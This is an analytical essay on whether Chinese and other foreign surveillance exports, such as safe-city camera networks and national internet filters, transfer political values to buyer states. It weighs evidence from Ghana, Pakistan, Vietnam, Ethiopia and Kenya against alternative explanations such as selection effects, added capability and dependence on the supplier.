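# Do imported AI systems carry their builders' political values into recipient countries?

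## What is exported, and what it would mean for it to carry values

Many governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America watch their streets with equipment designed by foreign companies, usually networks of police cameras with face recognition. A few governments worldwide have also bought filters that monitor and block a whole country's internet traffic. Chinese companies lead the market for camera networks, and American and European firms sell rival systems or supply parts. Scholars and officials disagree about whether buying these systems changes how a government rules. Some think the buyer also takes on the political habits of the producing state. Others hold that rulers use the equipment for what they already intended, and a third group points to the debts and technical ties that remain after the sale. The same dispute now extends to language models, AI systems that write answers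 to questions and so, unlike cameras, can produce political statements.

### Cameras and filters

A safe city system, also marketed as a "smart city", connects street cameras to a police control room. The cameras send video over a dedicated network to a data centre, where software picks out faces and number plates and compares them with stored records. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar* describes a system with Huawei cameras that scans faces and plates automatically and alerts the authorities to anyone on a wanted list. Officers in the command centre watch the feeds live. They can also search old footage, which matters more for politics because they can look for someone who was of no interest when the footage was recorded. According to RTInsights' *Huawei Safe City Platform Aims to Reduce Dubai Crime*, the platform that Dubai's police chose has six parts: a command centre, video surveillance,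 road safety, a 4G radio network, a communications network and a data centre.

Two projects called "safe cities" can have little in common. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts 73 safe city agreements in 52 countries up to September 2019. It includes any agreement with at least one of Huawei's public safety products, which range from number-plate readers to crowd and social media monitoring. An agreement might cover a whole country or a single commercial development.

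A network filter works on internet traffic, which travels in small packets that each carry an address and some content. An ordinary router needs only the address. Deep packet inspection also examines the content and pattern of the packets in real time, so an operator can recognise which application someone is using and block it or slow it down. Encryption hides the text of most web pages from the operator, but the name of the site often travels unencrypted when a connection opens. The operator can also often recognise a virtual private network (VPN), a tool people use to get around blocks, by its traffic pattern.

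The best-documented export of this kind comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company whose co-founder, Fang Binxing, is nicknamed the "father of the Great Firewall", China's own censorship system. In September 2025 hacktivists published about 600 gigabytes of files from the company and a partner laboratory. The research group InterSecLab used the leaked files to identify the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as clients, along with a fifth that it could not name. Geedge's main product sits in the path of internet traffic at major data centres. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*, an operator can use that position to set rules for a single user, capture unencrypted pages and passwords, and insert malware into a connection. Ben Wagner, a professor of human rights and technology, notes in The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on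 millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* that centres for monitoring mobile calls are common worldwide, but internet filtering for the general public is rare.

Much of a filter's work is matching traffic against lists, so it is a less clear example of AI than face recognition. It is still relevant here because the leaked files show in unusual detail which decisions the vendor makes and which the client makes.

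### The sale

Ghana's purchase is a fair example of the package. Roberts (2023), in *Safety and regulating risks*, reports that the government signed a US$176 million contract in 2012 with Huawei and a second Chinese firm for 800 cameras. A 2018 contract covered another 8,400. The Export-Import Bank of China provided US$200 million for this second phase and Barclays Bank of Ghana provided US$35.5 million. The project also includes 50 number-plate readers at checkpoints, a backup data centre, a video transmission network and analysis software. The first contract works out to US$220,000 per camera, so most of the money evidently went on other things.

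Loans of this sort are usually "tied". Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025), in *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, write that the Export-Import Bank typically requires borrowers to buy at least half of the goods from Chinese vendors. Interest is low and repayment starts late. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* reports that Chinese prices are often 30 to 40 percent below Western ones, and that buyers are also attracted by the absence of the political conditions that usually come with Western aid. State credit is common in the large deals that make the news, but not in the trade as a whole. Chilukuri and Scanlon cite an estimate that only about a tenth of China's overseas digital projects between 2015 and 2022 had direct state-backed loans, and they add that surveillance platforms are often sold without any.

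Vendors also promise results. One Huawei presentation that CSIS examined credited an unnamed "XX Safe City" with a rise in citizen satisfaction from 60.2 to 98.3 percent, but gave no date or source.

After installation, the supplier tends to stay to train local staff, maintain the system and in some cases help run it. Industry experts in Brazil told Chilukuri and Scanlon that several municipalities had agreed to running costs they could not afford. When renegotiating, the Chinese suppliers usually kept the base price and added services, such as flood monitoring and traffic optimisation, which tied the city more closely to the supplier.

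The sellers named repeatedly are Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua. The last two account for 60 percent of the world's surveillance camera sales, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon, and Huawei has put smart city services into more than 700 cities. Their ties to the Chinese state vary. A central state-owned company holds a majority stake in Hikvision, and the state owns 12 percent of Dahua. CSIS calls Huawei state-owned, whereas Chilukuri and Scanlon list it as private and employee-owned, with nearly $800 million in government grants in 2024. American firms entered this business early. IBM coined the term "smart city" in the 1990s, and Cisco and Microsoft sell such systems abroad. Systems often mix Chinese and American parts. In São Paulo, Chilukuri and Scanlon visited a company whose cameras combine Chinese hardware with American chips and AI software. It is hard to say whose values a buyer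 of those cameras would be importing.

Most of the Chinese sales fall under the Digital Silk Road, which Beijing launched in 2015 as the digital branch of its Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure. It has no master plan. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes a flexible framework in which the central government sets broad priorities and leaves the rest to companies, which sometimes apply the label to commercial projects that already existed. According to the paper, the initiative has expanded since 2023 beyond cables and telecom networks into technical standards, training and the governance of AI.

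The Digital Silk Road label is fading. Only 16 countries ever signed a memorandum under it, and none has done so since 2020. But the trade is still growing. Chilukuri and Scanlon report record Chinese technology investment in Belt and Road countries, and smart city exports to more than 100 countries. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* reports that a survey of 11 African states found Chinese suppliers in all of them. Those states have together spent at least US$2 billion, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). In 2026 Namibia's president, visiting Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, acknowledged a Chinese commitment of about $14.4 million for a smart city pilot, according to Telecompaper's *Namibia secures CNY 98 mln from China to boost digital infrastructure*. That July Huawei (2026) held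 a summit in Johannesburg where one of its vice-presidents offered governments a move to "AI-native governance". Counts of countries or cities don't show how many of the cameras work, and several of the larger totals come from Washington institutes that want the United States to compete harder.

### Four meanings of "carrying values"

Suppose the interior ministry of a country with elections and a heavy-handed police force buys 2,000 cameras, face recognition software and a command centre from a foreign company. Three years later, the police are arresting more opposition activists. A critic concludes that the system carried its builder's values. The critic may be right, but that claim could mean at least four different things, each requiring different evidence.

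The ministry might have become more repressive without the cameras. It had kept paper files on activists for a decade, and arrests were already climbing. Governments inclined to repress are more likely to buy these systems, so imports and repression appear together even if neither causes the other, a problem known as selection. A better test would compare the ministry with a similar one that wanted the same system but did not get it, perhaps because the loan fell through. If arrests rose just as fast there, the cameras do not explain the increase. Counts of buyers cannot show whether imports cause repression. CSIS found 71 percent of Huawei's agreements in countries that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberty, classed as partly free or not free. Chilukuri and Scanlon use the same percentage to argue that illiberal regimes are the most likely adopters. But 71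 percent of the agreements were also in middle-income countries, and income predicted adoption about as well as the freedom rating did.

The ministry may instead have always wanted to identify people at opposition rallies, but managed only ten a month when officers searched through photographs by hand. With the new software, it identifies three hundred. This is a capability effect, in which the government does more of what it already wanted to do and its aims haven't changed. The effect is no milder for the people arrested. An observer would look for a jump in numbers or speed without new kinds of target, and would expect much the same jump from equally good equipment of any origin.

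Pakistan's experience comes close to that last test. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the first version of the country's national web filter, installed in 2018, to technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. In 2023 Geedge's technology replaced it, with components from Niagara Networks of the United States and Thales of France. The authorities kept filtering after the builder changed from a firm in a democracy to one with roots in China's censorship system, which suggests that the wish to filter was Pakistan's own. The new technology may still have influenced what they blocked, but nobody has published a comparison of what was blocked before and after the switch.

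Geedge's leaked files support the same conclusion. Tong and Cai (2025), in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, describe an interface through which the client's own staff decide which VPNs to allow or block. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, found few block lists in the leak, since the company regarded them as customer data. They took 6.9 million website names from the files and tried to reach the sites from inside several countries. They found that 113,796 were blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar, so two clients of one vendor evidently block on very different scales. However, the test does not identify whose equipment did the blocking, and a failed connection is a less reliable sign of censorship than the method the team could use in China.

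A ministry can also be dependent on a system, unable to leave it even if its officials dislike it. Suppose that in year six the ministry wants to change supplier, or to switch off face recognition and keep the cameras. Only the supplier's engineers can alter the software, rival equipment will not connect to the data centre, and the loan has nine years to run, so the ministry renews the contract. Evidence of dependence would include renewals without a competing bid and quotes for replacement that the ministry could not afford. The clearest evidence would be a ministry dropping the system once someone offered to pay for the change, which would show that it had been dependent and had not adopted the builder's values. Dependence can coexist with local control. Geedge's clients choose what to block, while the company, as Tong and Cai report, updates the underlying inspection system remotely from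 China.

The critic's sentence most naturally refers to the remaining possibility, value transfer, which is a change in the recipient's political aims, norms or rules that comes from the builder. Before the purchase, the ministry pursued opposition politicians and left petitioners alone. Then a group of its officers takes the supplier's training course abroad. The next year, a regulation worded much like the supplier country's own makes "disturbing social harmony" a ground for entry on the watch list, and petitioners begin to appear on it. To call this value transfer, an observer would want to find no earlier domestic draft of the rule, a traceable route from the builder, and no such change in ministries that bought equivalent equipment elsewhere. The rule should also stay in force after the cameras break, because if it lapses with them, the ministry was only using the equipment it had.

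Claims of value transfer often fall short of this demanding standard. Tong and Cai argue that governments adopting Geedge's products are aligning their idea of "normal" internet governance with Beijing's. Their evidence covers the product and Chinese policy documents, but not what officials in Myanmar or Ethiopia thought normal before the purchase, and they note that Geedge's foreign clients already had long records of censorship. Whether Beijing planned to export its values would not settle whether recipients adopted them. Weber (2024), in *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology*, finds no apparent unified Chinese strategy to export repression, but still worries that widespread sales and Chinese influence over technical standards will make heavy surveillance seem ordinary.

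The four can occur together, and capability transfer is hard to distinguish from value transfer in one case, a product's default settings. If the command centre's software alerts officers whenever a crowd forms, they may start treating crowds as a police matter even though the ministry never had. Whether that counts as a new aim depends on whether they then switch the alert off, ignore it, or write it into their orders.

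### Questions for a country case

Almost no real country allows the clean comparisons that are possible in the invented one. Asking the same four questions about each case partly makes up for this.

The main way to avoid mistaking selection for an effect is to check what the state did before the contract, using records of arrests, blocked websites or phone tapping from those years. Without such records, any abuse that comes to light after installation looks like a consequence of the cameras.

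If the buyer asked for a system, that weakens the case that values were transferred at the moment of purchase, though the buyer's aims may still shift later. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) lists price, availability, gaps in infrastructure and local security threats among the reasons for African purchases, all of which point to demand from the buyer. It also matters which part of the state asked, because a police force and a transport department may want the same cameras for different purposes.

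If police arrest more of the same kinds of people after an imported surveillance system arrives, that suggests the system made them better at what they already did. New offences or new categories of suspect suggest that it also carried its builder's values, provided that someone can trace those changes to the builder. Sometimes little changes, because the cameras fail or there aren't enough staff to watch them.

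One way to separate the builder's influence from the rulers' is to compare how a system was used before and after a change of government that left the equipment in place. If new rulers turn the same cameras on different people, or stop using them against opponents, their aims account for the difference. If a government that campaigned against surveillance continues it, the explanation may be dependence, or the habits of a police force that did not change with the cabinet. Myanmar's generals, who seized power in February 2021, took over a Huawei camera system that Human Rights Watch warned would strengthen their crackdown on demonstrators. Even this comparison needs care, because a coup also changes the courts, the police and the number of people in the streets.

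## The view that China's model of rule travels with its technology

The best-known statement of this view is Freedom House's *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*, in which Shahbaz (2018) wrote that a group of countries was moving towards digital authoritarianism "by embracing the Chinese model of extensive censorship and automated surveillance systems". On this account, Beijing exports a whole way of governing. Chinese firms sell the equipment, foreign officials go to China to learn how the state manages opinion, and restrictive laws follow when they return home. The model appeals because China grew rich while its ruling party stayed in power. In October 2017, Xi Jinping told a party congress that this record offered "a new option" to countries that wanted to develop quickly and remain independent.

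Polyakova and Meserole (2019), in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, put more weight on where the tools come from. In Xinjiang, the western region where China has held up to a million people in camps and prisons, police ran checkpoints with iris scanners and made residents install spyware on their phones. Polyakova and Meserole fear that Beijing will sell the tools it tested there to other countries. They cite Ecuador's street cameras as an example of another government using technology "built for China's political system", and mention fears that Venezuela's identity card, a ZTE project, will serve the same purpose as China's social credit scheme.

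*How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a 2020 essay by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, argues that technology has made surveillance cheaper. East Germany's secret police needed almost 100,000 employees and at least half a million informants to watch 16 million people. A government can now buy the technology and train a few officials to run it, often with Chinese help. Most of this describes a capability effect, since the dictators in the essay already wanted to watch their opponents. The essay makes a stronger claim about weak democracies, where a government may buy tools to fight crime and later use them against its critics, even if it had not planned to. That would be a change of aims, but the builder need not have suggested it, and the sellers named in the essay include Israeli, Italian and American firms.

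The view still has supporters. Brookings' *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* warns that the trade can "beget more autocracies abroad". Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025), in *China's Foreign Police Training*, argue that Chinese courses embed Chinese-led standards in police practice around the world. Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, writes about authoritarian states rather than China alone, and sees their ability to suppress any protest as the main danger.

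Some of the apparent agreement comes from a shared source, Shahbaz's report for Freedom House. Of the 65 countries surveyed, Shahbaz counted 18 where Chinese firms were supplying AI surveillance and 36 whose officials or media staff had attended Chinese seminars. Polyakova and Meserole give the same two numbers, and Samuel Woodhams, writing in The Diplomat in 2019, repeats the first. The World (2018) pointed out that the US government is Freedom House's main funder. This funding does not make the counts wrong, but they cover only sales and seminar attendance.

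### The argument from design

A camera network might favour one kind of politics even if nobody promotes it. This idea goes back to *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), in which the American political theorist Langdon Winner objected to treating tools as neutral until someone uses them well or badly. His most famous example is about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Drawing on a biography of Robert Moses, the official who had them built, Winner wrote that Moses chose the height to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who had no cars. Later scholars disputed the story, but Winner's argument doesn't depend on it, or on anyone's bad intentions. Another of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000. Although nobody had plotted against small farms, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about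 4,000 to about 600 in roughly a decade after the machine came into use.

Winner also observed that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, because investment and habit soon fix the early choices. A country that imports a finished system arrives after that stage. Suppose a firm develops a camera platform for police who need no judge's permission to search. An officer can trace a face across the city in a few clicks, and the software has no box for a warrant number, no automatic deletion and no log that an outside inspector can read. A foreign police force could ask for these features, but it would have to pay and wait for them, while the unrestricted search would work from the first day. The design would influence how officers worked even if they knew nothing of Chinese doctrine. *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology*, a report by the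 International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad, gives some reason to think real products tend to be designed this way. The report says China's approach prioritises the government's absolute control over surveillance data and puts little or no emphasis on protecting citizens from the state.

How much follows from Winner's argument depends on his distinction between technologies that require a particular political arrangement and those that are only "strongly compatible" with one. An atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command, whoever owns it. Advocates of solar power said only that their panels were strongly compatible with local self-government. Face recognition doesn't require one-party rule, because democracies use it too. It may well be strongly compatible with a police state, since a searchable store of faces helps anyone who wants to find opponents,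 but this is equally true of a system from California or Tokyo. Weiss (2020), in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, notes that Saudi Arabia buys from Huawei and also from Google, Amazon, Britain's BAE and Japan's NEC.

Winner's argument therefore supports a claim about surveillance systems in general better than it supports one about Chinese systems. Supporting the second claim would require comparing a Chinese platform with a rival and finding differences in defaults, access rules or record-keeping that change how officers work. Neither Shahbaz nor Polyakova and Meserole attempt this. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, argue that philosophers have tied Winner's question too closely to single artefacts and their immediate effects. If they are right, a comparison of software settings would also miss slower effects, such as a gradual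 shift in what officials regard as ordinary policing. Such a shift is more difficult to observe, and tracing it to a supplier is even more difficult.

The internet is an awkward precedent for the thesis. Polyakova and Meserole begin with a 2010 speech in which Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, argued that the spread of communications technology would lead to more freedom and democracy. But China's leaders took a network that Americans had built and imposed the world's most elaborate censorship on it. Luke Fernandez, who teaches Winner's essay alongside an article by the political scientist Taylor Boas on internet control in China and Saudi Arabia, quotes Boas's conclusion that the internet "has no inherent political logic". If the internet did not bring its builders' politics to China, believers in the thesis have to explain why Chinese cameras would spread China's politics abroad.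 They could answer that rulers had reason to resist what the internet brought but have reason to welcome surveillance. This is a good answer, but it means that the outcome depends on what the rulers want.

### What foreign officials learn in China

Norms may spread more easily through people than through software. In November 2017, officials from Belt and Road countries spent two weeks in China at a seminar on "cyberspace management". According to Shahbaz, they toured a company whose products included real-time monitoring of negative opinion and a "positive energy public-opinion guidance system". The following May, media officials and journalists from the Philippines visited for two weeks to learn about new media and "socialist journalism with Chinese characteristics". Senior media staff from seven Arab countries attended a three-week course.

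Files from China's Commerce Ministry provide a much fuller record. The Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* analyses descriptions of 795 courses for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic had moved the teaching online. The courses had 21,123 participants, nearly all from developing countries. A typical course had 25 places and lasted two or three weeks. The paper classes about a quarter of the courses as "clearly authoritarian", meaning that they explicitly taught practices that liberal democracies regard as infringing personal freedom, such as administrative control of the media. Another tenth were "potentially authoritarian", for instance because they taught technologies that a state could use for surveillance. The largest group, 35 percent, covered subjects such as pest control, tourism and soybean production.

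The technical courses also had political content. Classes on beekeeping and bamboo forestry began with the guiding principles of the latest party plenum. In a seminar on port management for central and eastern European officials, at least two or three of the fifteen topics concerned China's reforms, its poverty programmes or its handling of Covid-19. One researcher devised the categories and worked from course outlines, so another might have found a share other than a quarter. The common political introduction is less open to dispute because it appears in hundreds of the files.

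The best data on Chinese training of foreign police come from Greitens and colleagues, who documented 863 training events for 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. The yearly number rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, then fell during the pandemic and has only partly recovered. They verified 12,024 trainees and estimate a little over 20,000 in total, or roughly 145 officers per country. That is a small number for changing how a police force thinks, unless the trainees are senior or the true total is much higher. The total may be much higher, because Chinese institutions report more courses than anyone can trace. In 2022 an instructor at the Xinjiang Police College recommended confidentiality rules for trainees, arguing that hostile foreigners could exploit sensitive material.

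Most of the police courses look ordinary. Of the 172 on criminal law enforcement, more than half dealt with drugs. Another 53 courses concerned public order and the protection of leaders, and most of those covered riots, crowds or "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for suppressing unrest and protest. But almost every course, whatever its subject, started with China's "national conditions" and its police system, and trainees regularly took home a volume of Xi's speeches. A few courses went further. In 2024, for example, the Xinjiang Police College taught Pakistani officers about China's "preventive counter-terrorism struggle in Xinjiang and its effectiveness". A police force that adopted this approach would begin to watch a whole population for signs of trouble, which would change the purpose of its work as well as its effectiveness.

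Sellers sometimes take part, as when speakers from ZTE appeared at seminars on safe cities and video surveillance in Shenzhen in 2022 and 2023. Companies also train their own customers, but Greitens and colleagues leave those courses out of their count. This is a serious gap in judging whether norms arrive with equipment, because the vendor's staff are the people officers meet after a purchase. Reports about Huawei employees in Uganda and Zambia suggest that such contact can go well beyond instruction.

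It is unclear whether the trainings change what foreign officials do. The political scientist Maria Repnikova, whose research Weiss cites, finds that they aim more at showing off China's success than at teaching foreigners to adopt Chinese practices. The calligraphy, tai chi and sightseeing on many timetables fit that description. It fits less well in Solomon Islands, where a Chinese police team spent 190 days in 2025 and visited more than 70 communities and 20 schools to promote the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era model of community policing and social control. Nobody has published a study of what Solomon Islands officers did differently afterwards, and the Atlantic Council's analysis does not cover effectiveness. Greitens and colleagues write at one point that the trainings already shape norms in recipient countries and at another that their impact is "largely unknown". Their data support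 only the second statement.

### Laws said to copy China's

Legislation should offer the clearest proof that norms have moved between countries, because anyone can compare the texts of laws. Shahbaz cites Vietnam, where officials attended a Chinese training in April 2017 and a cybersecurity law that "closely mimics China's own law" followed in 2018. Shahbaz also cites Uganda and Tanzania, which passed restrictive cybercrime and media laws after Chinese companies and officials had become more active in Africa.

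Vietnam is the strongest of the three cases. Its National Assembly passed the *Law on Cyber Security* (2018) in June of that year, twelve months after China's Cybersecurity Law took effect. Both laws ban categories of speech, put duties on network operators, protect critical infrastructure and require companies to store data inside the country. After the vote, Reporters Without Borders called the Vietnamese law largely "copy-and-paste". *Vietnam's Cybersecurity Draft Law* (2017), an article in The Vietnamese, described the draft as "almost identical" to the Chinese law, though its author admitted having no evidence that the government had copied. The ministry in charge said that it had studied China's law, along with those of Japan, the Czech Republic, South Korea and the United States, so some Chinese influence is documented.

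Vietnam and China forbid much the same kinds of speech, but Vietnam's law took its wording from earlier Vietnamese legal texts. RSF singled out its bans on "denying the revolution's achievements" and "offending national heroes". Vietnam's Publishing Law of 2012 already forbade both in print. Viet Tan, a Vietnamese opposition group, argued that the authorities had taken language from the penal code and earlier political indictments and applied it online. In 2017, before the law existed, prosecutors charged two citizen journalists with "conducting propaganda against the state". The matching passage in China's law, Article 12, refers to national honour, subversion and the overthrow of the socialist system.

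The evidence that Vietnam copied its data storage rule from China is mixed. Article 37 of the Chinese law puts the duty on operators of "critical information infrastructure". Vietnam's Article 26.3, according to Global Compliance News' *The National Assembly of Vietnam passed the Law on Cybersecurity*, covers domestic and foreign companies that provide internet or telecom services in Vietnam and handle users' personal data. On paper, that is broader than the Chinese rule it supposedly copied. Vietnam also had its own precedent, a 2013 decree that required news sites and social networks to keep at least one server in the country.

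Most likely, China's law gave Vietnamese drafters a framework, and perhaps some confidence that foreign companies would tolerate it, but the drafters already wanted to punish criticism of the party. If this counts as value transfer, it did not depend on imported equipment or even on the seminar, because China had adopted its law in November 2016, five months before the training, and anyone in Hanoi could read it. Another article in The Diplomat says that comparing any country's controlled internet with China's has become "somewhat of a cliché".

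The timing of Tanzania's laws counts against the simplest version of this view. Weiss, who is otherwise sceptical of the thesis, writes that Tanzania passed laws in 2015 that mirrored China's, and Woodhams writes that several Tanzanian laws mimic Chinese ones. Neither compares the texts. Tanzania passed its Cybercrimes Act in 2015, before China adopted its Cybersecurity Law, so any Chinese model must have been an older rule that neither author names. At an event co-sponsored by China's internet regulator, Tanzania's deputy communications minister praised China for replacing foreign social media with sites that were "safe, constructive and popular". Weiss places this remark after the 2015 laws had passed, so the minister's admiration, though it looks genuine, cannot explain them.

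Both African countries also had older laws to draw on. Tanzania's 1976 Newspapers Act made it a crime to publish a false statement "likely to cause fear and alarm to the public". The penal code Uganda inherited from Britain contained the same words, until Uganda's Supreme Court struck down the offence in 2004. Tanzania's 2015 act extended the crime of false publication to computers. Uganda's Computer Misuse Act dates from 2011, and the country's most conspicuous new internet measure in 2018 was a daily tax on using social media, for which China offered no model.

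Shahbaz's own survey includes a rule that Russia adopted before China. In 2014 Russia began to make popular bloggers register as media outlets, and Iran, China, Egypt and Cambodia later brought in comparable requirements. A government can copy Russia's approach, which relies on harsh laws and pressure on internet companies, without buying anything. Polyakova and Meserole expect it to suit more governments than China's because it is cheap and needs no national firewall.

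No study has yet shown that training or contact with China made legal change more likely. Shahbaz reports cases in which restrictive laws followed seminars, but neither is rare. In his sample, 36 of 65 countries had sent people to Chinese seminars and 18 had passed new surveillance laws or directives since June 2017. If the two were unrelated, about ten countries would still appear on both lists by chance. A proper test would compare the dates of courses and laws in countries that sent many officials and in similar countries that sent few. Greitens and colleagues' dataset makes that feasible for police training. Even then, a government planning a crackdown might send more officials to China because of its plans, so a seminar could precede a law without causing it.

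### What Beijing wants

The evidence that China intends to export its model of rule is stronger for its training of foreign officials than for its technology sales. At least eleven ministries and party departments have run courses for these officials in recent years, and the Commerce Ministry's files all contain much the same political introduction, which requires planning. Chinese police academics write openly that training foreign forces helps to "export" the country's law enforcement concepts. At a 2019 conference, security officials tied this training to "telling the story of Safe China". For technology, the International Republican Institute found no apparent unified strategy to export repression. Companies willing to take risks sell to markets that competitors ignore, and the state supports them. China has no law on who may buy surveillance equipment from its firms or for what purpose.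 Repressive governments can therefore get the technology they want without anyone in Beijing having decided that they should.

Weiss thinks that Beijing's aims are mostly defensive. Its talk of a Chinese "solution" serves to make room for autocracies in a world that liberal democracies dominate, and it does not try to replace foreign governments with copies of its own, as the Cold War powers did. Several of Shahbaz's own examples fit this reading. When Beijing pressed American airlines and Marriott to change their websites, it wanted them to treat Taiwan, Hong Kong and Tibet as parts of China, and was not asking any other country to change how it governed.

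A defender of the thesis can accept all of this. A party that wants less criticism of its own police benefits when heavy surveillance seems normal around the world, whether or not it cares how Tanzania is governed. That motive would explain why a course on beekeeping includes lessons on party rule. It would not lead Beijing to tell other governments whom to repress, and Chinese officials insist that each state may define terrorism for itself. Greitens and colleagues report that China has taught its counterterrorism methods in courses for Myanmar since 2019, having accepted the Myanmar military's description of Rohingya Muslims as terrorists.

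## The view that local rulers decide what the tools are for

China's readiness to accept the Myanmar military's definition of a terrorist fits another account of the trade, in which the buyer decides what a system is for and the supplier goes along. People who hold this view agree that governments abuse imported surveillance systems, but deny that the wish to do so came with the equipment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Don't blame China for the rise of digital authoritarianism in Africa* (2021) adds the moral argument that accusations against Beijing overlook "the active role of African agency" in buying these systems, and so fail to hold African leaders to account for how they use them.

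### One lender, three policies

Much of the fieldwork behind this view predates the big safe city contracts. *Media Development with Chinese Characteristics* (Gagliardone, 2014) draws on interviews in Ghana, Kenya and Ethiopia between 2008 and 2013 with ministers, officials, free-speech groups and telecom employees. The interviews in Kenya and Ethiopia also included staff of Chinese technology companies and Chinese journalists. All three countries borrowed from China to build communications networks, but their governments wanted different things from the internet.

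Ethiopia's government wanted a state monopoly. In 2006 ZTE offered it $1.5 billion in credit, backed by the China Development Bank, and ZTE and Huawei later supplied another $1.6 billion. The monopoly's chief executive told the researcher Iginio Gagliardone that the government had to "hold all keys" or real change would be impossible. In Kenya's competitive market, Huawei and ZTE shared the first national fibre network with a French company, and the private operator Safaricom split a later contract between Huawei and Sweden's Ericsson. The senior civil servant at Kenya's information ministry said, "China is not bringing an ideology." In Ghana, Chinese loans of $30 million and $150 million paid for the government's own plans to put public services online.

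Ethiopia is a more informative case than Kenya because China financed a policy there that it had not followed at home. China had expanded its own phone network through competition between companies, but in Ethiopia it financed a monopoly, and Gagliardone thinks the network worked badly as a result. A lender intent on spreading its own model would have advised against the monopoly.

These interviews were mostly about cables, phone networks and broadcasting, and officials have good reason to describe a foreign lender as obedient. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, Gagliardone (2020) applied the argument to surveillance, saying that China's system of control would be hard to package for export because it grew by trial and error over two decades and relies on Chinese norms and bureaucracies. Gagliardone also says that Chinese officials have consistently avoided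 presenting their country as a model, while Huawei and ZTE do present it as one, citing Chinese cities as proof that their products work. The point about officials is hard to reconcile with Xi's offer of "a new option" in 2017, or with the lessons on party principles in the Commerce Ministry's courses.

Gagliardone's main evidence is again Ethiopia, which received almost half of the $6.8 billion that China lent for communications in Africa between 2000 and 2016. If the loans spread authoritarian control, the effect should be visible there. But after Abiy Ahmed became prime minister in 2018, exiled critics started news outlets and the government invited bids for part of the telecom monopoly. This opening did not last. War broke out in Tigray in November 2020, the region lost phone and internet service for long periods, and the authorities arrested journalists.

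The reversal doesn't support the thesis that China's political model spreads with its technology, since the same Chinese-built network had also supported the opening. But it exposes a weakness in Gagliardone's view, because domestic politics can explain an opening and a crackdown equally well after the event. The view is testable only if some evidence would count against it, for example if governments with similar aims regularly used Chinese systems more harshly than systems built elsewhere.

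### Why officials buy

Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, investigated buyers' motives worldwide. A research team searched company, government and press reports in four languages for Chinese policing platforms that governments adopted between 2008 and 2019, and found them in at least 80 countries. The team counted a project only if it included software that combined data from several sources and supported a command centre, so buying cameras alone did not qualify.

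Countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt these platforms. A country's level of democracy made little difference. Greitens's findings only partly support the view that buyers drive the trade, because Beijing's priorities matter too. The paper describes these associations but leaves out the statistics, which are available on request, so readers can't tell how large the effect of crime is or whether something else, such as the growth of big cities, would account for it.

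Adoption of surveillance systems follows crime rates more closely than one would expect if crime were only an excuse for watching the opposition, since rulers of fairly safe countries can use that excuse too. The correlation doesn't settle the matter, because high crime may also make the excuse easier to believe. Greitens argues more persuasively that the people who sign the contracts are often mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety departments, who want less crime and more investment before the next election. A closed, ready-made Chinese system is quicker to get running than the open systems that American officials prefer, and a mayor who chooses it for that reason is probably not thinking about China's political system.

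Bulelani Jili, who did eleven months of fieldwork in Nairobi, compares Kenya with Uganda and South Africa in *Africa's Demand for and Adoption of Chinese Surveillance Technology* (Atlantic Council, 2023). Kenya's government adopted the technology mainly in response to terrorism, above all the 2013 attack on Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre, which killed 67 people. Uganda and South Africa gave crime as their reason.

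Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, also attributes demand for surveillance systems to weak policing, tight budgets and the public's wish to see the state do something. After the Westgate attack, a surveillance system let Kenya's government show people that it was trying to prevent another. The desire to be seen acting helps to explain why governments keep buying systems that have little record of reducing crime, since visible cameras can serve a politician even if crime doesn't fall. Huawei projected a 15 percent fall in violent crime in Islamabad, according to figures that Gagliardone takes from The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to Beijing. Crime fell in 2016 but had risen by a third by the end of 2018.

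Most of this evidence is what officials say they want, and few would tell a researcher that they hoped to track the opposition. Jili allows that a government may buy a system for a legitimate reason and then use it to monitor protests.

### The same uses with other suppliers

Motives are hard to observe, so it is more useful to compare how tools from different suppliers are used. If police use Israeli, Italian, German or American tools the same way they use Chinese ones, the builder's politics does not explain what the police do.

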